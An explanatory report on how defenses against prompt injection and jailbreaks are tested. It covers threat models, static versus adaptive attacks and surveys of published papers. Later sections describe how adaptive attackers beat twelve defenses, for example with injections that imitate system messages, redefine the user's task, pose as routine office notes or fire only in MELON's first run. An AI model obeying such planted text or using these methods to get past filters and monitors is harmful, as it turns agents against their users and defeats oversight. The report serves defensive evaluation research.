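# How defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks are evaluated, and how far the published results can be trusted

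## How defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks are tested

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text in response to text. Companies build them into chatbots, search tools and agents, which are systems that let a model use tools such as an email account or a bank's payment interface. Two kinds of attack use the text these systems read to make them misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in data that the model reads, intending to make it act against its user. Researchers have proposed many defenses against both, mostly in papers that report how often attacks still succeed with the defense running. How reliable those figures are depends on how the defense was tested.

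### Two attacks with different victims

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) give a mild example of an injection in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. A shop uses a model to summarize customer reviews, and one reviewer adds a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and report that the product is bad. The model complies, and a shopper who reads the summary has no reason to suspect anything.

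As an example of a jailbreak, suppose a developer trains a homework helper to refuse to write pupils' essays. A pupil gets one anyway by asking for a scene in which a character reads a finished essay aloud. The user is the attacker here and is happy with the result, but the model has done what the developer didn't want. A more dangerous request could also harm the public.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction between a jailbreak, which comes from the system's primary user, and an "indirect" prompt injection, which comes from a third party and often harms the user. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where users override an operator's instructions, but below, "prompt injection" means only the third-party kind. Injection works because the system's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email all reach the model as one sequence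 of text. Only special markers separate them, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains. A model that is good at following instructions will tend to follow any instructions in the email too.

An injection test involves two tasks, the user's and the attacker's, and the tester can check whether the model carried out each one. A jailbreak test involves one forbidden request, and someone has to judge whether the answer actually fulfilled it.

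### Families of defense

The simplest defenses add text to the prompt. One wraps untrusted text in special delimiters and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Another, called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A second type of defense trains the model on examples of attacks, so that it learns to ignore planted instructions or refuse disguised requests. A third type, filters, uses a separate classifier before or after the model to block inputs or outputs that look malicious.

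Hidden checks depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. The system might ask a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model does not repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and the system rejects the text.

The last family of defenses enforces rules outside the model, in ordinary code or in the product's design, so that a successful attack on the model can do only limited damage. One example is Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025) discusses with approval and some reservations in *New prompt injection papers*. It lets an unsupervised agent do at most two of three things in a session: read untrusted input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for the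 approach. Its automated attacker ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations, and the only defense that held was a check on the model's responses in application code, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the attacker was after secrets embedded in the system, and code can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognize a slanted product summary.

These families do not cover every defense. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts defenses by the stage at which they act and includes methods that intervene while the model is generating its answer, for instance by steering it away from unsafe words. Jia and colleagues' division is more useful for evaluation. They separate prevention, which is meant to get the right task done despite the attack, from detection, which is meant to notice the attack. A detector can raise false alarms,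 so its developers also have to report how often it does.

### One evaluation, step by step

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a widely used test environment for agents, ran an evaluation that has the usual parts.

The researchers first chose GPT-4o as the agent to defend. Their benchmark simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Every pairing of a user task with an attacker goal from the same environment is a test case, so the workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 cases. The four environments together have 629. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in an email or on a web page.

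Debenedetti and colleagues then attacked the agent with a fixed message that presents the attacker's task as something important to do before the user's own. After the run, code checks the simulated environment for the transfer or the email. They preferred this to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an attack succeeded, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Jailbreak tests seldom have that option because there is usually no environment to inspect, so HarmBench and similar benchmarks use a model to classify the answer. Xu and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes the response and the original harmful request and returns true or false. They deliberately leave out the disguised prompt because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

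Finally, the researchers ran the user tasks with no attack, to measure how much each defense hurts ordinary performance. Of the four defenses they reported on, the best at stopping the attack was a rule that makes the agent pick the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. The attack succeeded in 7.5 percent of cases under this rule. Many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something, so the rule often removes the tools the attack depends on. In 17 percent of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, and the rule cannot help there.

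Choices made at each of these steps can change the result. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a defense paper, uses 130 AgentDojo pairs and counts success both strictly, when the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, and loosely, when it only tries to. With the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the default instructions, no attack succeeded. But in the transcripts, the agent often put off financial actions because the request was vague, so at least part of the zero success rate was due to hesitation. The experimenters therefore added an instruction telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

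### The numbers that come out

Four rates do most of the work in this literature:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = attack cases in which the attacker reaches the goal ÷ all attack cases
- False positive rate (FPR) = harmless inputs that the defense flags or blocks ÷ all harmless inputs
- Benign utility = user tasks completed with no attack present ÷ all user tasks
- Utility under attack = attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects ÷ all attack cases

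Take an invented email assistant, tested with and without a filter that stops the run whenever it flags a message.

| Count | No defense | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks run without attack | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, completed | 40 | 34 |
| Attack cases | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, attacker reaches the goal | 80 | 6 |
| Of these, user's task completed, no side effects | 100 | 70 |
| Harmless messages shown to the filter | none | 400 |
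| Of these, flagged | none | 48 |

The filter cuts the ASR from 80/200 (40 percent) to 6/200 (3 percent), with an FPR of 48/400 (12 percent). Because a stopped run completes nothing, benign utility also drops, from 40/50 (80 percent) to 34/50 (68 percent), and utility under attack drops from 100/200 (50 percent) to 70/200 (35 percent). An abstract that gave only the 3 percent ASR would be accurate but would omit the false alarms and the lost utility. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of messages an agent has to read. If false alarms are independent, an agent that reads five harmless messages has a chance of 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 percent, of triggering at least one.

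Real results can be just as lopsided. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a static attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports the opposite failure. A known-answer detector, one of the hidden checks described above, missed every attack, giving it a false negative rate (the share of attacks that a detector lets through) of 1.00. Its FPR was 0.00, as it would be for any detector that never flags anything.

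Some papers use variants of these measures. Tasks such as summarization have no clear pass or fail, so Jia and colleagues replace the ASR with an "attack success value", which measures how well the model performs the attacker's task on average. They also object to reporting a defended model's utility only relative to a reference model, since both may perform poorly.

### What the attacker knows and may spend

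These rates mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) is a guide written for the older field of adversarial examples, which are inputs, classically images, changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It treats the threat model as part of the defense and points out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits what counts as a successful attack. Someone who beats a defense by going outside its stated assumptions has learned something useful but has not broken it.

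The threat model includes the attacker's access and attack budget. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and internals and can compute which changes to the input would help most. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, which may include probabilities or just the final text. The attack budget is the number of queries, amount of computation or human hours an attacker may use on a case. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) allow a large budget, arguing that a defense is not secure in any sense a cryptographer would accept if it can be broken by a day's computation on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

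Tests also differ in whether the attacker takes the defense into account. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs, written before the defense existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from how much access the attacker has. An attacker with only a chat window can still adapt by trying an input, seeing what the defense blocks and rewording.

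Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defense works. This principle comes from the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe even if it falls into enemy hands, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, where the tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) links the same principle to the white-box tests that became the most common kind in research on adversarial examples.

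A defense that works only while nobody understands it could fail at any time, because designs leak, vendors publish them, and a patient attacker can infer a good deal from repeated queries. This is a risk even though most attackers, such as someone planting text in a product review, may not have read the defense paper. Kerckhoffs's principle does allow secrets, but Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A hidden check could meet both conditions if it draws a fresh random key for every input, but not if it depends on nobody knowing it exists.

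### What a fixed list can show

Suppose a defense faces a fixed attack *a*₀ on a set of test cases. Write *s*(*a*, *c*) = 1 if attack *a* succeeds on case *c*, and 0 otherwise. A static evaluation reports

ASR(static) = average over cases *c* of *s*(*a*₀, *c*).

A capable attacker may choose from a much larger set *A* of possible attacks, and needs only one that works:

ASR(worst case) = average over cases *c* of the maximum of *s*(*a*, *c*) over all *a* in *A*.

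Since *a*₀ belongs to *A*, the worst-case figure can never be smaller than the static figure. The static figure is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, but a defense paper needs an upper limit. Nobody can search all of *A*, so testers approximate the worst case by attacking as hard as they can. Debenedetti and colleagues take a small step in that direction by running several attacks and counting a case as lost if any attack succeeds.

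The gap between the two numbers can be arbitrarily large. A filter that searches for the exact opening words of the benchmark's attack message would score an ASR of 0 percent but miss any attack that worded them differently. A trained defense can unintentionally come close to this if its training data resemble the test list. According to Jia and colleagues, several papers on trained defenses measured effectiveness mainly with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a set phrase. In the PIGuard experiment, newly generated attacks from AutoDojo reached an ASR of 8.2 percent, compared with 0.0 percent for the static attack. That rate is low, but higher than the static attack's rate against the same model with no defense.

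Statistical sampling does not justify generalizing from a fixed list of attacks to new ones. A pollster can generalize from a sample because the people in it resemble the people outside it, but attackers choose their inputs after the defense is in place, and they choose the ones that work. Even if a low attack success rate (ASR) did hold for new attacks, the risk would depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. If each attempt against the hypothetical filter had an independent 3 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent.

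Static tests are useful for showing that a defense doesn't work. If it fails against old, public attacks, no one needs to build a stronger attack to prove it inadequate. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and NIST asks researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves. When outsiders have tried to break published defenses, many of the defenses have failed.

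### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means that someone else obtains a published result again with the same method in the same setting. The same model, defense code, attack list and success test should again give a result near 3 percent. This can fail for reasons such as missing code or the randomness in models' answers. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack can have a high ASR and still not work consistently from run to run.

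Replication means testing whether the published conclusion holds with new data, models or attackers. Jia and colleagues did this for two trained defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, by testing the released models on other tasks with other injected instructions. Even if other labs can exactly reproduce a result on a fixed set of attacks, the conclusion that the defense stops prompt injection can still fail when an attacker adapts to it.

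## What surveys of published papers find

Several groups of researchers have read large numbers of security papers and recorded whether each one names the exact model tested, whether it reports any measure besides the attack success rate (ASR), and which attacks it uses. These surveys show how common a practice is, which gives a reader some idea of what to expect from the next paper, but they don't show whether a particular result is wrong. An ASR may be reproducible even if the paper calls its model just "GPT-4", and careful documentation doesn't make a defense strong.

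### Missing details

Evertz, Risse and colleagues coded papers the most thoroughly, in *Chasing Shadows* (2025). They looked for every paper from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the work, at four security conferences (IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS and USENIX Security) and four software-engineering conferences (ICSE, ISSTA, FSE and ASE). A keyword search found more than 1,000 candidates, and they kept 72 after reading the abstracts and, where necessary, the full texts.

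Fifteen reviewers checked these papers for nine pitfalls, which are methodological flaws that can distort a result or keep others from reproducing it. Two reviewers read each paper independently and marked each pitfall as present, partly present, likely present, not present, not applicable or unclear. Each pair then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the 25 of 648 ratings on which a pair could not agree. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, with a mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), so other reviewers would probably have reached somewhat different counts.

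Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or partly present. Authors discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls that the reviewers rated as at least likely. These five matter most for tests of a defense:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers where present | Partly or likely present | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | Readers cannot tell exactly which model the authors used | 53 | 9 | 0 |
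| Data leakage | Training data may overlap with test data, or include data nobody would have in practice | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Authors extend findings to models they did not test | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| Prompt sensitivity | One fixed or vague prompt serves for every model | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Unchecked labels | A language model labels data or judges outcomes, and nobody validates its verdicts | 8 | 7 | 9 |

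Model ambiguity was by far the most common problem, fully present in 73.6 percent of the papers. A name like GPT-4 covers several versions, called snapshots. Open models also circulate in quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Either difference can change how often attacks succeed, as Evertz and colleagues confirmed in their own experiments. Someone who wants to check an ASR of 3 percent on "GPT-4" therefore doesn't know which version to run.

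The finding that every paper has a pitfall is less serious than it sounds. The list has nine pitfalls, and one of them, an ambiguous model, is at least partly present in 62 of the 72 papers, so few papers could have avoided them all. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid. Researchers who use a company's model usually can't find out what it was trained on, and Evertz and colleagues accept this. The low rate of discussion is harder to excuse, because stating a limitation takes only a sentence or two. None of the 62 papers with an ambiguous model mentioned the problem, although giving a version number and a date would often have fixed it.

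The number of papers marked for data leakage may be a poor guide to whether a given result is wrong. In 27 of the 47 affected papers, the reviewers had no direct evidence of leakage and marked it as likely for reasons such as a test set having been online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues then tested for this kind of leakage themselves. They gave seven models the first half of 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on a code change) and 100 functions from a well-known public dataset of software vulnerabilities, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them. This doesn't clear the 27 papers, which used other data and models, but it does mean that "likely present" should be read as a reason to check for leakage rather than a finding of error.

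Of the 72 papers, 38 study the security or safety of language models themselves, and these include attacks as well as defenses. The other 34 use models as tools, for example to find or repair bugs in software. Evertz and colleagues chose not to attribute pitfalls to individual papers, so readers can't calculate a separate figure for defenses. The averages by topic show that papers on the models' own security and safety did no worse than the rest. These papers fully showed an average of 1.8 of the nine pitfalls (about 20 percent), compared with 2.5 for papers on repairing vulnerabilities.

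None of the nine pitfalls concerns attacker strength or false alarms, so a team could avoid all nine and still test its defense against only ten old attack prompts.

### What authors measure

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks. They count 20 that evaluated attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone, though their comparison table seems to show 18. In that table, 14 of the 28 cover how far a defense lowers the ASR, and only five of those 14 also cover whether the defended model stays useful. Xu and colleagues point out that without a measure of usefulness, a defense that makes the model always give safe-looking but uninformative answers can pass as robust.

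The comparison is a little unfair to the older work because Xu and colleagues took the columns of their table from their own evaluation framework, Security Cube, and three of its metrics were new. One of these, the stability of an attack, has no entry for any of the 28. But usefulness is not a new idea, so the choice of columns doesn't explain the gap there.

Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026) give the largest count of defense papers, excluding benchmarks and surveys, in *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*. They searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed work, and added the references on defenses from NIST's report, which gave them 250 works. Of these, 71 proposed, built and benchmarked a defense for a text model. Another 17 works met the same criteria, bringing the total to 88 up to August 2025.

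Most of the 88 studies report an attack success rate (ASR). Some use other measures of detection accuracy or measures of their own. Many don't report how much the defense degrades the model's ordinary work. Correia and colleagues don't say how many, but the omission was common enough that they left this information out of their catalog of defenses. In several studies, they could not tell whether people or a judge model had decided which attacks succeeded. Of the 88 studies, 54 (61 percent) released at least part of their code.

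Correia and colleagues also found that reported results mostly cannot be compared across papers. They describe three studies that appear comparable, since all three reported an ASR for the same attack, using the same version of Llama 2 and the same set of harmful requests. Even so, the ASR against the undefended model differed from study to study. The studies had split the data differently, used slightly different variants of the model, or set a different temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Suppose one paper reports an ASR of 3 percent and another 6 percent under nominally identical conditions. If the undefended rates were 30 and 60 percent, both defenses reduced the ASR by 90 percent, and the lower figure is not evidence of a better defense.

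They advise authors to report the false positive rate (FPR) next to the ASR, and say the false negative rate is unnecessary because it equals the ASR. The two rates are equal only if every attack the detector misses succeeds. The model behind the detector may refuse the request or ignore the planted instruction, so a system can have an ASR of 10 percent even if its filter misses half of all attacks. If a paper reports only the 10 percent, readers may credit the filter with stopping attacks that the model resisted.

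### Where attack and defense papers appear

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards breaking systems more than protecting them. Zhang took 16 systematization-of-knowledge papers, a type of survey common at security conferences, and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defenses, mostly by title and by how the survey describes them. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The count covers AI security broadly, including privacy attacks and facial recognition, and not only language models.

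The ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends a lot on which surveys are included. One of the 16, on black-box attacks with adversarial examples, cites 34 attack papers for every defense paper. Surveys about a defensive method, such as guardrails against jailbreaks, cite more defenses than attacks. Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and got an average ratio of 2.15 to 1 from the 15 that allowed the calculation. Averaging ratios gives lopsided surveys a lot of weight, and adding up the papers in all 21 gives about 1.6 to 1. For prompt injection alone, there are slightly more defense papers than attack papers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched Google Scholar up to October 2025 and kept 37 attack papers and 41 defense papers.

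Zhang's breakdown by conference is more useful for judging the other surveys:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |

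The four security conferences in the table are the same four that Evertz and colleagues covered in *Chasing Shadows*. In Zhang's corpus, security venues published 90 defense papers and AI venues published 297. If defenses for language models follow this pattern, most of them appear at conferences outside the *Chasing Shadows* sample. Researchers at those conferences may document their models better or worse than the security researchers did, and we can't tell which from the 73.6 percent figure.

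Zhang also thinks defenses face a stricter standard than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, whereas readers expect a defense to hold across models, datasets and attackers, and to keep the system useful. This seems right as a description of what the two kinds of paper claim, but it is less clear that authors and reviewers enforce the stricter standard when they test a defense. If they did, many more defense papers would report whether the system stayed useful, and more would include an attacker who had tried to get around the defense.

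### Which attackers the authors used

How far a low ASR can be trusted depends most on the choice of attacker, which the surveys count least well. Correia and colleagues list the pair GCG and AdvBench as the most common benchmark attack in their 88 studies, appearing in 25. GCG is a white-box method that searches for a string of text that makes the model comply with a harmful request, and AdvBench is the set of harmful requests released with it. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutating and recombining them, appears in 11 studies. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt based on the target's replies, appears in 10.

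The 25 studies that used GCG did not necessarily test their defenses adaptively. Correia and colleagues call GCG an adaptive attack, and it does adapt its strings to a model. But researchers often generate the strings on one model and reuse them on another, which makes them a fixed list. Even when researchers generate new strings for a study, they may do so with the defense switched off.

Nasr and colleagues are stricter about what counts as an adaptive attack. They say that defenses are usually tested in one or both of two ways, neither of which they consider adaptive. One is to reuse fixed sets of malicious prompts from earlier work, for which they cite eight examples. The other is to run a generic optimizer such as GCG on a fairly small computing budget. If an adaptive attack is one aimed at the particular defense under test, their standard is the better one, and the name of an attack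 is not enough to show whether a paper's evaluation was adaptive.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar judgment about prompt injection. They write that existing defenses and benchmarks still rely mainly on "heuristic templates", meaning attack texts written by hand or by rule. By contrast, 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey use automated optimization. That figure counts attacks, however, and doesn't show which attacks were used to test defenses. The distinction between hand-written and optimized attacks also differs from the one between static and adaptive attacks, since people can write adaptive attacks by hand.

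In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked more closely at 22 attack studies that had released code, prompts or other materials. They list limited adaptive testing of defenses among the reasons results are hard to compare, and warn that their findings describe the studies they selected, not the whole field.

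*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers, 18 of them on defenses. No benchmark in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, such as a planted document that corrupts an agent's memory and changes what it does weeks later. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore no evidence of whether a defense stops such attacks. Chu coded the papers alone, so agreement between raters could not be measured, and advises readers to treat each count as accurate to no better than plus or minus one, a margin that makes little difference to a finding of zero benchmarks.

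A count of how many defense papers at each conference used an adaptive attacker is hard to find and may not exist. Producing one would take a lot of work, because someone would have to establish for every paper whether the attack ran with the defense switched on, whether the attack's designers had taken the defense into account, and how many queries or hours they had spent. Authors don't always report these details, and when they do, the details may be in an appendix.

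In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compared seven defenses that enforce rules outside the model. They chose the seven as leading examples of this approach, so the set is small and is weak evidence about defenses in general.

| Defense | How it limits the agent | Results or costs in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
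| Dual-LLM | Separates the model that reads untrusted text from the one that can act | None, since it is only a design |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it | 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks solved under attack, against 84 percent undefended; nearly three times as many tokens |
| FIDES | Labels data as trusted or untrusted and checks the labels before an action | No headline figure |
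| Progent | Checks every tool call against permission rules | ASR down from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB |
| Conseca | Writes a policy for the task from trusted context | Not reported |
| RTBAS | Labels data flows and screens tool calls | About 2 percent loss of utility |
| FORGE | Checks actions against formal policies | Not reported |

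Narisetty and colleagues warn that the last column mixes units because the original papers use different ones. Progent's entry is a drop in attack success rate and RTBAS's is a loss of utility, so the two can't be ranked on those figures. The column has no figure for three of the six defenses that are more than a design.

Even these seven are hard to score on adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues state in their abstract that every defense of this kind has faced only static benchmarks, but they later report that Progent's developers built adaptive attacks against the language model that updates the system's rules, and described them in an appendix. They also mention AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose developers retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. A reader classifying Progent's evaluation would call it static from the main results but adaptive from the appendix, although the attacks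 there target only one part of the system.

A mark of "static only" also doesn't mean that a defense is weak. Rules in ordinary code are a harder target than a classifier, because the attacker must get the agent to do damage while obeying them. Narisetty and colleagues objected that nobody had yet put this whole group of defenses through systematic, independent adaptive tests, but they had no result showing that such defenses would fail as earlier ones had.

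## Published defenses attacked again by adaptive attackers

Someone has to attack published defenses again, with their design in mind, to show whether they work. Counting how authors tested them is not enough. The largest such effort is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, a team of fourteen from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. It appeared in October 2025 and again at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team attacked twelve defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, and got ASRs above 90 percent against most of them.

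### The attack loop

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, runs each one against the defended system to score it, selects the most promising, and updates the candidates or the method of producing them before the next round. Because the defense is on during every test, the attacker can learn what gets past it even without knowing how it works.

Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

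- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which pieces of a text to swap. The team considers them unreliable for language and used GCG, the best-known one, against only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. The model gets five tries per session and sees the system's response and a score after each. It runs 32 sessions per case, and the training strengthens whatever worked.
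- Search keeps a pool of earlier attempts, which a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrites for up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

To guide the search, a second language model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But an attacker can raise its score without achieving anything. Against one defense, the reinforcement learner learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it but proved nothing about the defense. The team therefore checked the attacks by hand.

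The researchers attacked each defense with the methods they expected to work best against it, rather than running every attack on every defense. This is fair if the question is whether any attack can succeed. They used the search attack on the eight defenses they tested on AgentDojo, and human contestants also attacked at least five of those. They used reinforcement learning on the other four defenses, and also used the gradient attack on one of them, RPO.

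### Why each family failed

Three of the twelve defenses add text to the prompt. Sandwiching repeats the user's request, Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and RPO adds wording that an optimizer has tuned to block known jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, static attacks had ASRs as low as 1 percent against Spotlighting and sandwiching, while the search had ASRs above 95 percent against both. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO in 98 percent of cases and the gradient attack in 96 percent. Spotlighting and sandwiching are supposed to keep the model's attention on the user's task, but successful injections often presented the attacker's action as something that task required, which repeating the request does nothing to prevent.

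Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, which is a defense against jailbreaks, succeeded in 100 percent of HarmBench cases. StruQ is meant to make a model ignore instructions in its data, but the attacker got it to print a chosen phrase in every case tested. MetaSecAlign had reported an ASR of 2 percent on AgentDojo, which rose to 96 percent. These models had learned to resist attacks that resembled their training examples, and the reinforcement learner got around this resistance mostly by imitating system messages. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks didn't generalize either. Training the classifiers did help when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, but only against the kind of attack they used.

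MetaSecAlign's training did slow the attacker. The search succeeded in every case against Llama 3.3 70B, the model MetaSecAlign was built from, and took a median of 14 queries, compared with 37 against MetaSecAlign.

The four filters were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search reached a success rate of 71 percent against PIGuard and at least 90 percent against the others. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes about a company procedure. A filter that receives only the note can't check whether the user asked for the procedure, and blocking every such note would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

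Data Sentinel and MELON rely on hidden checks. Data Sentinel runs a version of the secret-key test on a model trained to be especially sensitive to injections. To beat it, an attacker had to pass this check and also make the main model do a different task, such as classifying spam when the user had asked about sentiment. The main model did the attacker's task correctly more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as with no defense. The successful injection redefined the user's task and never told the model to abandon it.

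MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarize the data. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, instructions in the data probably caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. The search had no information about this design but still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 76 percent on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that attackers know how a system works. When the team gave the attacker the MELON paper and its implementation, the attacker soon wrote injections that applied only to the first run, and the ASR rose to 95 percent.

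### What the undefended model shows

Seven of the defenses work with any agent model, so Nasr and colleagues could run them on the same AgentDojo cases and compare the results with those of an undefended agent.

| Defense | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 |
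| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A paper that tested a defense with that attack on that model would report an attack success rate of 0 percent even if the defense did nothing.

On Gemini, only PIGuard and MELON show the usual pattern of a perfect score against static attacks that collapses under an adaptive attack. Spotlighting barely reduced the static attack's success rate, from 30 to 28 percent. Its 1 percent figure was measured on MetaSecAlign, where the static attack succeeded in only 5 percent of cases even without Spotlighting. For several of these defenses, an old static attack on a more vulnerable model would therefore have been enough to reveal the problem.

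Some defenses did lower the search's ASR on GPT-5 Mini, which fell from 75 percent to 47 percent with Spotlighting and to 49 percent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would close this gap. That's plausible, since the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot from run to run, but they haven't shown it.

### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the search on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with an agent model. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

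This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and only one of them had to succeed. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75 percent, and the search beat the other two. So the result is good evidence that a successful attack existed for every scenario, but weaker evidence that a typical human attacker is better than the search.

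The success rate per submission was far lower. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4 percent with MELON. This drop is weak evidence that MELON protects against someone who gets only a few tries, because per-submission rates don't measure the defenses well in either direction. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent with PromptGuard, though a filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so they had a reason to keep resubmitting variants of whatever already worked, and the people who tried the defended and undefended versions may have differed in skill.

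### Limits of the main study

Readers can't rank the twelve defenses by these results, as Nasr and colleagues say, because the attacks had different goals and targeted different models. Circuit Breakers' 100 percent attack success rate was measured on harmful requests from HarmBench, PIGuard's 71 percent on 80 AgentDojo cases, and StruQ's rate on attempts to make a model print a phrase.

The team allowed a large computing budget, but the search took fairly little computation. On Gemini, the median successful attack took 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. These medians exclude the cases where the search never succeeded.

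A more serious objection is that the search used each filter's confidence score to measure its progress, and the operator of a deployed filter could hide that score. In *AutoDojo*, the attacker learned only how often an injection had worked and didn't know which defense was running, but it still raised PIGuard's ASR on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28.0 percent. That is well below the 49 to 71 percent that Nasr and colleagues got, but the agent models and attack methods also differed, so the confidence score may explain only part of the gap.

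The team chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so they are not a random sample. Researchers who try to break a defense and fail may also never write it up. The results show that low published ASRs are often wrong, but not what share of all defenses adaptive attacks would break.

### Broader tests and better-informed attackers

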